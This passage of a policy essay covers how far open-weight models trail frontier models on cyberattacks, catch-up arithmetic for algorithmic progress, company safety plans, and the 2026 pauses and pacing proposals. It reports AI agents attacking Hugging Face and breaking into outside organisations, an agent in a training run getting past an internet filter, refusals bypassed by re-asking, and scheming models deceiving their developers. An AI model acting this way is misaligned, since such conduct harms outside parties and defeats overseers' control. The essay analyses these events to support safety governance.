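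The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how far open-weight models trail the best closed models at cyberattacks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI gave models 70 narrow tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, with five attempts at each. On these tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also ran simulated attacks on whole networks. One required 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. In that attack, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it.

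AISI treats the network simulations as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them, but other tests give similar lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 finding that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a Lyptus Research study that compared models by the length of hacking task they could complete and found a lag of about 5.7 months. These studies use different tasks and models, so October's higher figure does not show that the gap widened after July.

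The lag between open and closed models is also a rough estimate of the gap between China and the United States, because the leading open-weight models in these tests are Chinese and the leading closed ones are American. For example, Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out in April 2026 and scored 151.6 on Epoch's index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 149.1, lower than Kimi K2.6, so including it does not narrow the estimated gap. Companies in either country could have stronger models that they have not released.

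The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks when it was released, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 on 41 real vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model beat GLM-5.2 but fell far short of the leading US models and could not complete the hardest exploits. This gap is hard to convert into months of lag, particularly if the leaders made a sudden jump that followers have not yet reproduced.

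Earlier jumps in capability took very different amounts of time to copy. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds that the open-weight model Llama-3-405B took more than a year to match GPT-4. But DeepSeek-R1 appeared only four months after OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, o1-preview, though R1 did not fully match it. AISI warns that its July result does not predict how soon open-weight models will reproduce the large cyber advances of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

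### Benchmark scores and dangerous capabilities

A developer can tune a model to public benchmarks without making it equally good at other work. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on public benchmarks with results on private ones, whose questions developers cannot study in advance. It finds that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Private benchmarks may overstate the gap, however, because people sometimes run them through outside providers whose versions of an open-weight model may work less well.

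Most benchmarks also consist of short tasks, whereas a serious attack may require a long series of steps in which one failure stops everything. This may explain why AISI found a longer lag in its network simulations, although the researchers couldn't tell whether the models lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. If a leading company blocks answers about advanced hacking, a model distilled from its remaining answers could also do well on general tests and still be weak at hacking. The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's poor showing on exploits.

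The points so far suggest that followers are further from dangerous capabilities than their scores imply, but differences in safeguards point the opposite way. An attacker needs a model that is capable enough and will help, and that may not be the most capable one. The developer of a very capable closed model can monitor customers, block requests and ban accounts. Open-weight models lack these protections, and users can often remove the refusals their developers trained into them. AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again, and Kimi K3 helped with attacks without refusing.

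A model that lags behind the leaders may therefore already be dangerous. In October 2026, Epoch's researchers reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack. GLM-5.3 was then about half a year behind the leading models, but browser users were already vulnerable to the attacks it could develop. The danger also depends on price. In AISI's July tests, each long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

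Capabilities in biology could spread differently, because a specialised model may need far less computing than a general one. Pilz and colleagues note that the protein-prediction system AlphaFold needed about a thousandth of the training computation of GPT-3. If a specialised tool like this became seriously useful for weapons, lags on general benchmarks would give little warning of its spread.

### Estimates of algorithmic progress

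Researchers express algorithmic progress as a yearly efficiency gain, $g$. If $g$ is 3, a developer can match a model from last year with a third of the training compute. Published estimates of $g$ vary widely.

The standard figure is about 3, from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues. The study used models from 2012 to 2023 and considered only pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage of training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts models tested on different benchmarks onto a common scale, estimates about 6, but the evidence is noisy. In its direct checks, the yearly improvement with a fixed compute budget ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 points on the study's capability scale.

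MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reaches much higher values using models from 2023 to 2025. For each capability level, the analysis finds the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fits a line to their compute over time. The median line corresponds to a 16× gain per year, so the compute needed halves about every three months. An average that gives some capability levels more weight yields 60× per year, with compute halving every two months. However, the forecast for the following year is about 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

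The estimates differ partly because MIRI's includes post-training, the later stages that teach a model to reason and follow instructions, and Ho's does not. Models that break efficiency records may also rely on distillation, synthetic data or tuning to the benchmarks, so their apparent efficiency can include work done by a stronger model or skill that doesn't carry over to real tasks. Because few developers disclose their compute, a few uncertain estimates can considerably change the slope of the trend line. Epoch's review found error bars on yearly efficiency gains ranging from 1.1x to 300x across the literature. The review gives a best guess of 10x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x, and notes that this guess might change from one day to the next.

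Algorithmic progress may depend more on growth in compute than on time. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help large models more than small ones: the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and training data. At $10^{15}$ FLOP (arithmetic operations), a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM, but at $3 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP it was 26 times as efficient. If this pattern holds at larger scales, much of the measured progress has come from spending more on compute, and a small developer would benefit less than the average suggests. The evidence for large models is weak, however, because the paper extrapolates to $10^{23}$ FLOP from experiments that stopped at $10^{18}$.

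### The catch-up time

These estimates can be turned into a rough catch-up time. Suppose the leader first reaches a capability using an amount of compute $C$, and another actor has only $C/k$. After $t$ years of algorithmic progress, the compute needed has fallen to $C/g^t$. The smaller actor catches up when this equals its own budget:

$\frac{C}{g^t} = \frac{C}{k}$

It follows that $g^t = k$, and taking logarithms gives

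$t = \frac{\ln k}{\ln g}$

| Compute available | $g = 3$ | $g = 6$ | $g = 16$ | $g = 60$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth ($k = 10$) | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 0.8 years | 0.6 years |
| One hundredth ($k = 100$) | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.7 years | 1.1 years |
| One thousandth ($k = 1000$) | 6.3 years | 3.9 years | 2.5 years | 1.7 years |

The choice of $g$ affects how long an actor takes to reach the leader's current capabilities as much as whether that actor is a fairly large company or a small one. An actor with a tenth of the leader's compute needs about two years at the standard estimate of $g$, while an actor with a thousandth needs less than that at the highest estimate.

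The formula assumes that the smaller actor's compute stays constant. If it grows by a factor $h$ each year, the denominator becomes $\ln g + \ln h$. Pilz and colleagues cite a doubling of chips' computing per dollar roughly every two years, so a constant budget buys about 1.4 times as much compute each year as the year before. With $k = 100$ and $g = 3$, this shortens the catch-up time from 4.2 years to 3.2. An actor that increased its compute fivefold each year, the rate the International AI Safety Report gives for the largest training runs, would need 1.7 years.

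The formula also assumes that everyone has the same methods, enough data and the engineers to use them. Secrecy or a shortage of skilled staff would lengthen the wait. Distillation could shorten it, and release or theft of the weights could end it immediately. If efficiency gains are larger for larger models, a small actor would have to wait longer than the formula predicts. The formula leaves out the compute needed to run a model, which may limit how much harm a person can do after obtaining it.

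In Epoch's data, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and DeepSeek's updated R1, released in May, have almost exactly the same score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took an estimated $3.3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to train, and R1 took an estimated $4.0 \times 10^{24}$, about one eighth as much. For that ratio, the formula predicts a lag of almost two years at $g = 3$ and about six months at $g = 60$, but the actual lag was three months. Perhaps DeepSeek already had more efficient methods, or Anthropic had not tried to minimise compute. The scores are also uncertain by several points. A single pair of models cannot settle the value of $g$, but it shows why the formula is a poor guide to competition between strong companies. The formula is better suited to an actor with far less compute and no access to a leader's model.

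### Why leaders meet new dangers first

Although others can catch up quickly, efficiency gains often don't erase the leader's advantage. Pilz and colleagues attribute this to two effects of better efficiency. It has an *access effect*, because more actors can afford a given level of performance, and a *performance effect*, because each actor can achieve more with its existing budget. For example, an improvement that lets a university match last year's best model also lets the leading company train a model better than this year's best.

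Their model compares a large investor, a medium-sized company and an individual, all with constant budgets. As efficiency improves, the large investor is the first to reach a new capability. The company reaches it later, and the individual later still, but by then the large investor has capabilities that neither of the others can reach. Leaders also tend to increase their budgets faster than everyone else and keep some of their discoveries secret, which makes their advantage larger than the model implies.

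If dangerous capabilities require high general performance, the largest developers will usually encounter them first. Governments that examine those few developers can therefore learn about a danger before it becomes common. People can prepare defences during the adaptation buffer, the interval between a dangerous capability's first appearance and its wide availability. Pilz and colleagues call this interval the "critical period" and want governments to require developers to share what they find during it. But developers have to test for a dangerous capability to find it, so part of the buffer may pass before anyone notices.

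The leader's advantage helps less on tasks where extra performance stops mattering. Programs for reading handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so even a vastly larger budget would now improve them very little. If performance at designing a particular weapon levelled off in the same way, followers could reach that level, and the leader's better model might offer no additional protection.

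### How long restrictions last

A restriction on the leaders alone is effective for roughly as long as their lead over the next unrestricted developer. If a company stops improving its models and its nearest rival is four months behind, the rival catches up in about four months unless it stops too. The company that stopped no longer benefits from the performance effect, but the access effect continues for everyone else.

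An agreement among all the main developers would last longer, because the actors outside it would have much less compute. Suppose the parties monitor every large cluster, and the biggest unmonitored one has a thousandth of the compute needed for a dangerous model. That cluster would become sufficient after 6.3 years if $g$ is 3, but after only 1.7 years if $g$ is 60 (last row of the table). To keep the same protection, the parties would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters, a problem that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also identifies. Barnett notes that monitoring would probably become impossible if one consumer graphics card were enough.

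Slowing algorithmic progress would generally extend the period more than finding additional hidden chips. At a yearly gain of $g = 6$, reducing the largest hidden cluster from a hundredth to a thousandth of the necessary compute adds 1.3 years to the original 2.6. Lowering $g$ to about 2.4 instead would double the original 2.6 years. This is why Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on AI research to hold back AI for more than a few months. Such restrictions would also limit research that can make harmless systems cheaper and more useful. If progress depends mainly on larger training runs, a ban on those runs would itself slow $g$, and governments might manage with fewer limits on research.

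Automated AI research would instead shorten the time others need to catch up. If algorithmic progress everywhere sped up by the factor of 1.7 that the AI Futures Project estimated for Anthropic, the 2.6 years would shrink to about 1.5. Some of the gains would remain secret at first, so the leaders might pull further ahead even as the eventual catch-up became faster. A government that waits to restrict AI research until AI does most of it may therefore face a more dangerous leader and have less time before others follow.

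## What AI companies can do alone or together

AI companies can change their own practices without waiting for a law or a treaty, so plans for a single company can start sooner than others. These plans would matter most if AI began to automate research in 2027 and governments had done little by then. But they depend on the company's lead over its rivals, which is usually small.

### One company without outside help

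Marius Hobbhahn works at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), he imagined a leading AI company asking him for a safety plan. The company expects to have AI that can replace its top researchers by 2027, and it will follow any plan that delays it by no more than three months. Hobbhahn was deliberately pessimistic and assumed there would be no major breakthrough in alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), no major treaty or law, and no company willing to stop racing.

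Hobbhahn thinks the plan has to achieve at least two things. First, the company must protect its model weights and research secrets by the time AI can replace a top researcher. He asks for at least level 4 on RAND's five-level security scale, enough to resist most routine operations by the best state hackers. Otherwise a thief could run the model without the company's safeguards, or the model could copy itself to outside computers. Second, the first AI that greatly speeds up research must not be "scheming" (secretly working against its developers), or the developers must be able to stop it from succeeding. The company would then use this AI for safety research, and Hobbhahn imagines it doing a century of human work in less than a year. The results would help the company make its next system trustworthy.

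Hobbhahn sorts his measures into two layers, and he expects a catastrophe if the first is missing. In the first layer, developers monitor their AI systems and limit the harm a deceptive system could cause. They also test whether these safeguards work, study why scheming develops, and strengthen security. The second layer includes better versions of today's alignment training, continued basic research, and more openness about developers' safety plans. It also includes a safety culture so strict that he thinks only militaries might have one today.

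Even a plan for one company includes steps that take years. Hobbhahn doubts that anyone could meet all the requirements of level 5 security within two or three years. Some protections that a company needs when AI takes over its research also take years to develop, so they will be ready only if the company starts early. Other steps are quick, such as giving the security team each new model about three months before release. Hobbhahn thinks companies probably can't build the culture he wants on short timelines. Its most important part is that leaders agree in advance on what evidence would make them stop, and then look for that evidence.

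He admits that the plan is inconsistent, since a company that refuses to wait more than three months may also refuse to pay twice as much to run an AI whose reasoning people can follow. One commenter pointed out that the plan assumes governments stay out, and so omits work that might bring them in, such as demonstrating dangerous capabilities to officials. The commenter also wanted a plan for companies that fall hopelessly behind. These companies could help the leader or together press governments to act.

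Redwood Research's plan for a hypothetical developer called "Magma", also from January 2025, focuses more on when the company should slow down. Magma keeps pace with its rivals until AI substantially speeds up its research, since a company that drops out early has less influence and no advanced AI to help with safety. Until then, it spends most of its safety budget on warning others about the risks, preparing to use AI for safety research, and improving its security. Once AI is speeding up its research, Magma can aim for AI systems that replace its human safety researchers, or use its position to help bring about a long, coordinated pause.

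Greenblatt's plan C, with its lead of two to nine months, follows much the same sequence. The small team in plan D cannot delay a model or redirect most of the company's compute, so it benefits most from safety methods that take so little time and compute that the company's leaders would accept them anyway.

These plans all end with some form of handover. When people can no longer check the AI's research as fast as it arrives, the company lets systems it judges trustworthy carry on, including by checking their successors. Judging whether a system is trustworthy is difficult because the company would like to use the AI's own research to do it. If the first system is deceptive and nobody notices, it can pass off a bad test of trustworthiness as a good one. People therefore need some evidence about the first system that does not depend on its honesty.

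At least one leading company has adopted part of this strategy. In *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (September 2026), OpenAI says its main goals include building an automated AI researcher, working with it on alignment, and keeping people involved in the self-improvement loop.

### How much work fits into a lead

Suppose a company has a lead of $\ell$ months and AI makes its safety research $s$ times as fast. If it spends the whole lead on safety, the amount of work it can do, in months at the old pace, is

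$W = s\,\ell$

If safety research goes three times as fast, a six-month lead yields as much work as 18 months at the normal pace. The table gives other combinations. The factor of 1.7 is the AI Futures Project's estimate of how much AI is speeding up progress at Anthropic, and 10 is Hobbhahn's example of a significant speed-up.

| Lead | $s = 1.7$ | $s = 3$ | $s = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | 2.7 months | 4.8 months | 16 months |
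| 2 months | 3.4 months | 6 months | 20 months |
| 6 months | 10 months | 18 months | 60 months |
| 9 months | 15 months | 27 months | 90 months |

The last column is hard to reach if any part of the work stays slow. Suppose AI does three quarters of a project ten times as fast, but the remaining quarter, spent waiting for training runs and human decisions, takes as long as before. The project then takes 0.25 + 0.075 = 0.325 of the original time, so it goes only about three times as fast.

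The formula also assumes that rivals don't speed up. If rivals' AI research goes $s_r$ times as fast, they close a lead of $\ell$ months in $\ell/s_r$ months, and the leader gets

$W = \frac{s}{s_r}\,\ell$

A leading company gains from automation only if AI speeds up its safety research more than it speeds up its rivals' capabilities research. If AI triples the speed of both, rivals close a six-month lead in two months, and the company completes six months' worth of safety research in that time, the same as without AI. If AI only doubles the speed of its safety research, the company completes four months' worth. This could easily happen, because a better training method shows up in test scores, whereas a deceptive system and a safe one may score the same on a safety test.

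Recent leads have been short. Epoch AI found that the top position changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and that companies held it for a median of about seven weeks. This count can exaggerate how close the race is, because a small difference between two models is enough to change the order, and a company may have a much better model that it has not released. But Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also thinks the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The upper end of Greenblatt's range therefore looks optimistic, unless the first company to automate its research greatly extends its lead.

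### Chains of conditions and layers of defence

Besides his two minimum requirements, Hobbhahn lists several things that he hopes will hold. The company's leaders must be trustworthy enough to use the AI for safety, no war must divert the project, no outsider must sabotage the training runs, and international governance must be good enough. With two more conditions from the discussion above, that the lead lasts long enough and that the AI's safety research produces something that works, there are eight. If each has a 90% chance of holding and they are independent, the chance that all eight hold is

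$0.9^8 \approx 0.43$

If a company is 95% sure of each link in the chain, it can be 66% sure of the whole chain. If it is 80% sure of each link, that falls to 17%. To be 90% sure of the whole chain, it would need to be almost 99% sure of every link.

The eight conditions are probably correlated, which would raise the chance of success. For example, leaders who take the danger seriously are more likely to pay for both security and safety research. If all eight conditions held or failed together, the chance of success would be 90%, compared with 43% if they were independent. The true value is probably between the two.

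Another reply is that many safety measures each add protection even if others fail. *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* describes alignment research, standards and monitoring, careful AI projects, and information security as interventions that can each improve the odds. On this view, catastrophe is not certain by default, and a company does not have to complete every measure to avoid it.

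Layering safeguards can reduce risk a lot, but it helps less when the safeguards miss the same actions. Suppose a company has three safeguards, each of which misses 30% of dangerous actions. If they fail independently, all three miss the same action only 2.7% of the time. If one dangerous action in ten is of a kind that all three miss, and they fail independently on the rest, the chance that an action gets through rises to 11%, even though each safeguard still misses 30% overall. Hobbhahn says that his own plan mostly stacks measures on top of one another, and that a better plan would use evidence to choose measures that fail in different circumstances.

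Layered safeguards do not remove every necessary condition, though. Three safeguards inside the company do not protect against a stolen copy of the model or a less careful rival that takes the lead. If layering reduced the necessary conditions from eight to three, and each had a 90% chance of being met, the plan would succeed 73% of the time. That is much better than the 43% chance with eight conditions, but still uncomfortably low when failure may mean a permanent loss of control.

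### The pauses of 2026

Until 2026, a company giving up some of its lead to work on safety was mostly hypothetical. OpenAI's first pauses came after its own agents attacked Hugging Face in July. In August, it announced that it had suspended some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Also in August, Anthropic said it had stopped external cyber evaluations and paused some riskier training for several weeks, after its models broke into three outside organisations during badly configured tests.

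On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused other training and testing of its most capable models. *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November, says the pause put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. OpenAI did not know whether other developers were applying comparable standards.

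Lotz reports that Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, or later if it was not satisfied with its progress. The company mainly wanted time to secure its model weights and improve its alignment work, and Amodei said that no incident or credible fear of one had prompted the delay. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, with more than 100 others to follow. It also found and fixed over 18,000 internal security problems. Finding so many problems at a company known for caution suggests that Hobbhahn's first requirement was still some way from being met.

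Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile blog post about Amodei's proposals, reports that Anthropic put further general releases of frontier models on hold until it could detect misuse better, while its rival Google released four new Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic had, however, released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier that month, according to Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол*. Both Anthropic and OpenAI said they meant to moderate the pace of development rather than stop it.

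If only the leading company delays, the delay helps only until the nearest rival catches up. Anthropic's six-week delay is nearly as long as the seven weeks that a company typically spent at the top, which is why Amodei called it "very substantial." But a company acting alone could not repeat such a delay many times and stay ahead.

Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, the company will not use the model for research on the capabilities of future models, although it may use it for safety work. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* is much longer than the voluntary period. A wait sets a minimum for Ord's generation time, here the interval between one AI researcher and its successor. A 90-day wait allows about four generations a year, a 60-day wait about six, and a 14-day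 wait 26. No company trains close to 26 frontier models a year, so the voluntary wait would barely slow anyone down today. Even the longer wait has a limited effect, since the previous model can keep doing research in the meantime.

None of these measures is a binding promise. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause without a significant lead over competitors, Semafor reported. In June, the company favoured a pause only if several well-resourced developers in several countries stopped under the same conditions, according to Fortune (2026). The November delay went further than that position required, but Amodei presents it and the other voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, so rivals cannot count on them to continue.

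Commercial pressure could discourage such delays. Anthropic went public in November, after warning investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests. Its shares rose about 5% on the day it disclosed the delay. That is some reassurance for executives who fear investors' reaction, but one day's trading is weak evidence of how shareholders would respond to losing the lead for a year.

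### From separate pauses to shared ones

If all the leading companies slow down together, none of them loses its place. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help make this possible. Their statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asks the government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", CNN reports. The tools could slow AI development if that became necessary, according to Fortune (2026), but the statement does not ask for an immediate slowdown. The signatories included Amodei, several other Anthropic founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the statement as companies, according to Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

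Support among employees does not guarantee support from their employers. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed, CEO Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival laboratories' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", as The Next Web reports in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Days earlier, Meta had joined Nvidia, Microsoft and others in presenting open-weight models as the path to safety.

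On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further than the letter, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow down now. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that the Hugging Face attack had shown what badly aligned agents could do together. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

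Amodei had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time could not deceive people or act on their own well enough for researchers to learn much about those dangers. Current models can, so he believes researchers would now make good use of the time. An extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could, in his view, greatly reduce the risk. His proposal has three steps:

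1. Every leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek coordination with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed on the need for pacing and promised similar access for evaluators. Elon Musk of xAI replied "Dario is right", but neither he nor Altman endorsed the whole plan. Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. The second step may need the US government's help, but President Trump rejected a slowdown.

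According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk added that research itself was unlikely to slow, but that companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. This would reduce misuse by customers, but a company could still use the same model internally to build the next one. Amadori, who works for the campaign group ControlAI, had made a similar objection to an earlier essay by Amodei on AI policy. *Alex Amadori's Shortform* argues that people will survive superintelligence only if governments restrict the development of powerful AI worldwide, not just its deployment.

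### Outside evaluators and the White House accord

A company that slows down wants to know whether its rivals are doing the same, but those rivals have an incentive to exaggerate their restraint. Evaluators embedded in AI companies could help, because they see training and internal use as well as finished products. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside large banks.

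They were also quick to set up. On 15 October, less than five weeks after Amodei's essay, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms. METR may not see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what was removed. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is at the lowest of three levels of access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

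The remaining restrictions matter especially for pacing. An evaluator who cannot see a model's design may miss an advance that is about to speed up further progress. Anthropic redacted the analysis of research bottlenecks from METR's November report. CNA also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and that the companies choose who reviews them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz praises the original commitment but thinks the companies have not fully kept it. He also worries that audits will not constrain a company that can ignore an unwelcome result.

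On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes it as an agreement to conduct independent evaluations. The accord also covers internal controls and oversight by company boards. It brought in companies that had not made Anthropic's pledge, including Meta, but it is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court. Even if an evaluation reveals that a company is moving too fast, it does not oblige the company to slow down.

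Amodei hopes that good practices will spread even without an agreement, through what he calls a "race to the top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) describes how he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. The effect is strongest when Anthropic is a leading company, but Amodei concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic then encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety, which is a bad bargain if even the best practices are inadequate. Recruitment may work quite well for spreading a practice such as giving evaluators office access, but it seems less likely to persuade a company to give up months of progress.

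### What the companies would have to agree on

Joint limits need a common measure of how capable a model is. OpenAI proposed one on 30 November, hours after Amodei published his second essay. Under its proposal, developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before their models crossed agreed capability thresholds. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that the first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

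Perplexity is a single number that tends to improve as models do, but it may be a poor basis for an agreement between rival companies. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while making its model far more capable by other means. Outsiders cannot check the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code, and OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce the limits.

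Competition law is a further obstacle. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. The Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially suspicious when competitors agree to limit what they produce. A pact between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to delay their next models could look very much like such an agreement. Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work.

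Companies can legally petition the government together, as in the July letter, and develop many kinds of safety standards jointly. Each can also decide by itself to delay a model or admit evaluators. A shared limit on training would gain the most time, but it is also the agreement most likely to need an exemption or a new law. The Indian Express reports in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* that Amodei wants companies to work on voluntary standards in the meantime because legislation is slow.

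In his November essay, Amodei set out principles for a law that would bind all the leading American developers. Besides the longer waiting period, it would require risk assessments when a company starts training a new frontier model, when it starts using one internally, and before release. Regulators could block any of these steps if the risk was unacceptable, and a qualified agency would set capability thresholds that models could cross only with matching improvements in safety. Companies would not need to make a pact, so competition law would be less of an obstacle, and they would no longer fall behind American rivals because of their caution.

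Such a law creates other problems. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length but never mentions aligning the officials who could shut it down. He also fears that large companies would write rules that keep out competitors. Amodei would exempt smaller companies, which partly answers the second objection, but it is unclear how a start-up could join the leading companies without a large legal team.

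Other critics doubt that the companies mean it. When Anthropic suggested in June that the world should have a way to slow or pause AI, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American, in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, that he did not think it was a genuine call to slow down. The later delay is some evidence against him, since Anthropic lost time in a close race. A delay of a few weeks does less to answer Mowshowitz's criticism. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks it can be, or of how the company would discover that it was wrong.

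Even if every American company slowed down together, Chinese developers could continue. Amodei says the American leaders are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, and AISI estimated that the lag in cyberattacks was as little as four months. If American companies spent a lead of four to twelve months entirely on safety research, with that research sped up threefold and Chinese progress unchanged, they would gain one to three years' worth of work. One company with a seven-week lead would gain less than five months' worth. Amodei therefore calls not only for pacing but also for tighter controls on chip exports to China and stronger protection against model theft, which companies cannot carry out without governments.

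## Keeping one country or alliance ahead

Amodei wants chip controls as well as a slowdown, because a country that is far enough ahead can slow down alone without being overtaken. Greenblatt's plan B relies on the same idea. In that plan, the US government takes the danger seriously but has no deal with China, so it widens the American lead and then uses one to three years of it for safety work. If AI made that work three times as fast, those years would produce as much research as three to nine years at the old pace.

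In *AI 2040: Plan A*, its July 2026 scenario about a US–China deal, the AI Futures Project uses "plan B" more narrowly. According to Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the project's plan B is to "Fight China", which means gaining time by sabotaging other countries' AI efforts.

### How a lead becomes time for safety

The government has to protect its models first, since a thief who copies one ends the lead at once. It also has to restrict its rivals' access to chips. With fewer chips, rivals train their own models more slowly and can run fewer copies of a model they have stolen or distilled. But restricting chips can make the models harder to protect. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* raises the possibility that Chinese developers who lose access to chips will try harder to steal from American laboratories.

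At home, the government must either merge the leading developers or supervise them all, because otherwise a pause at one American company mainly helps another. It then has to slow them down near the dangerous stage. If it acts too early, it uses up the lead studying systems that reveal little about the dangerous ones, and if it acts too late, there is no time left for safety work to help. To choose the moment, the government needs a good estimate of the lead, which Epoch's data put at either four or six months depending on the definition. Barnett and Scher still list measuring the American lead as an open research question.

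The United States might be able to slow down for longer than the length of its lead. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo argued that Chinese progress largely piggybacks on American progress, so slowing the United States also slows China. If Chinese developers moved at half their usual pace while the Americans stood still, a 12-month lead would last 24 months. Kokotajlo therefore proposes that the United States regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules.

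In the last step, the leader uses its position to set terms for other states. It could offer chips, access to advanced AI or a share of the profits to those that accept limits and inspections. The nuclear precedent is discouraging. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and offered to give them up under the Baruch Plan, but the Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb in August 1949. AI might give a leader more to offer than the bomb did, but the American lead in AI is much shorter than four years.

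### Project, supervision or alliance

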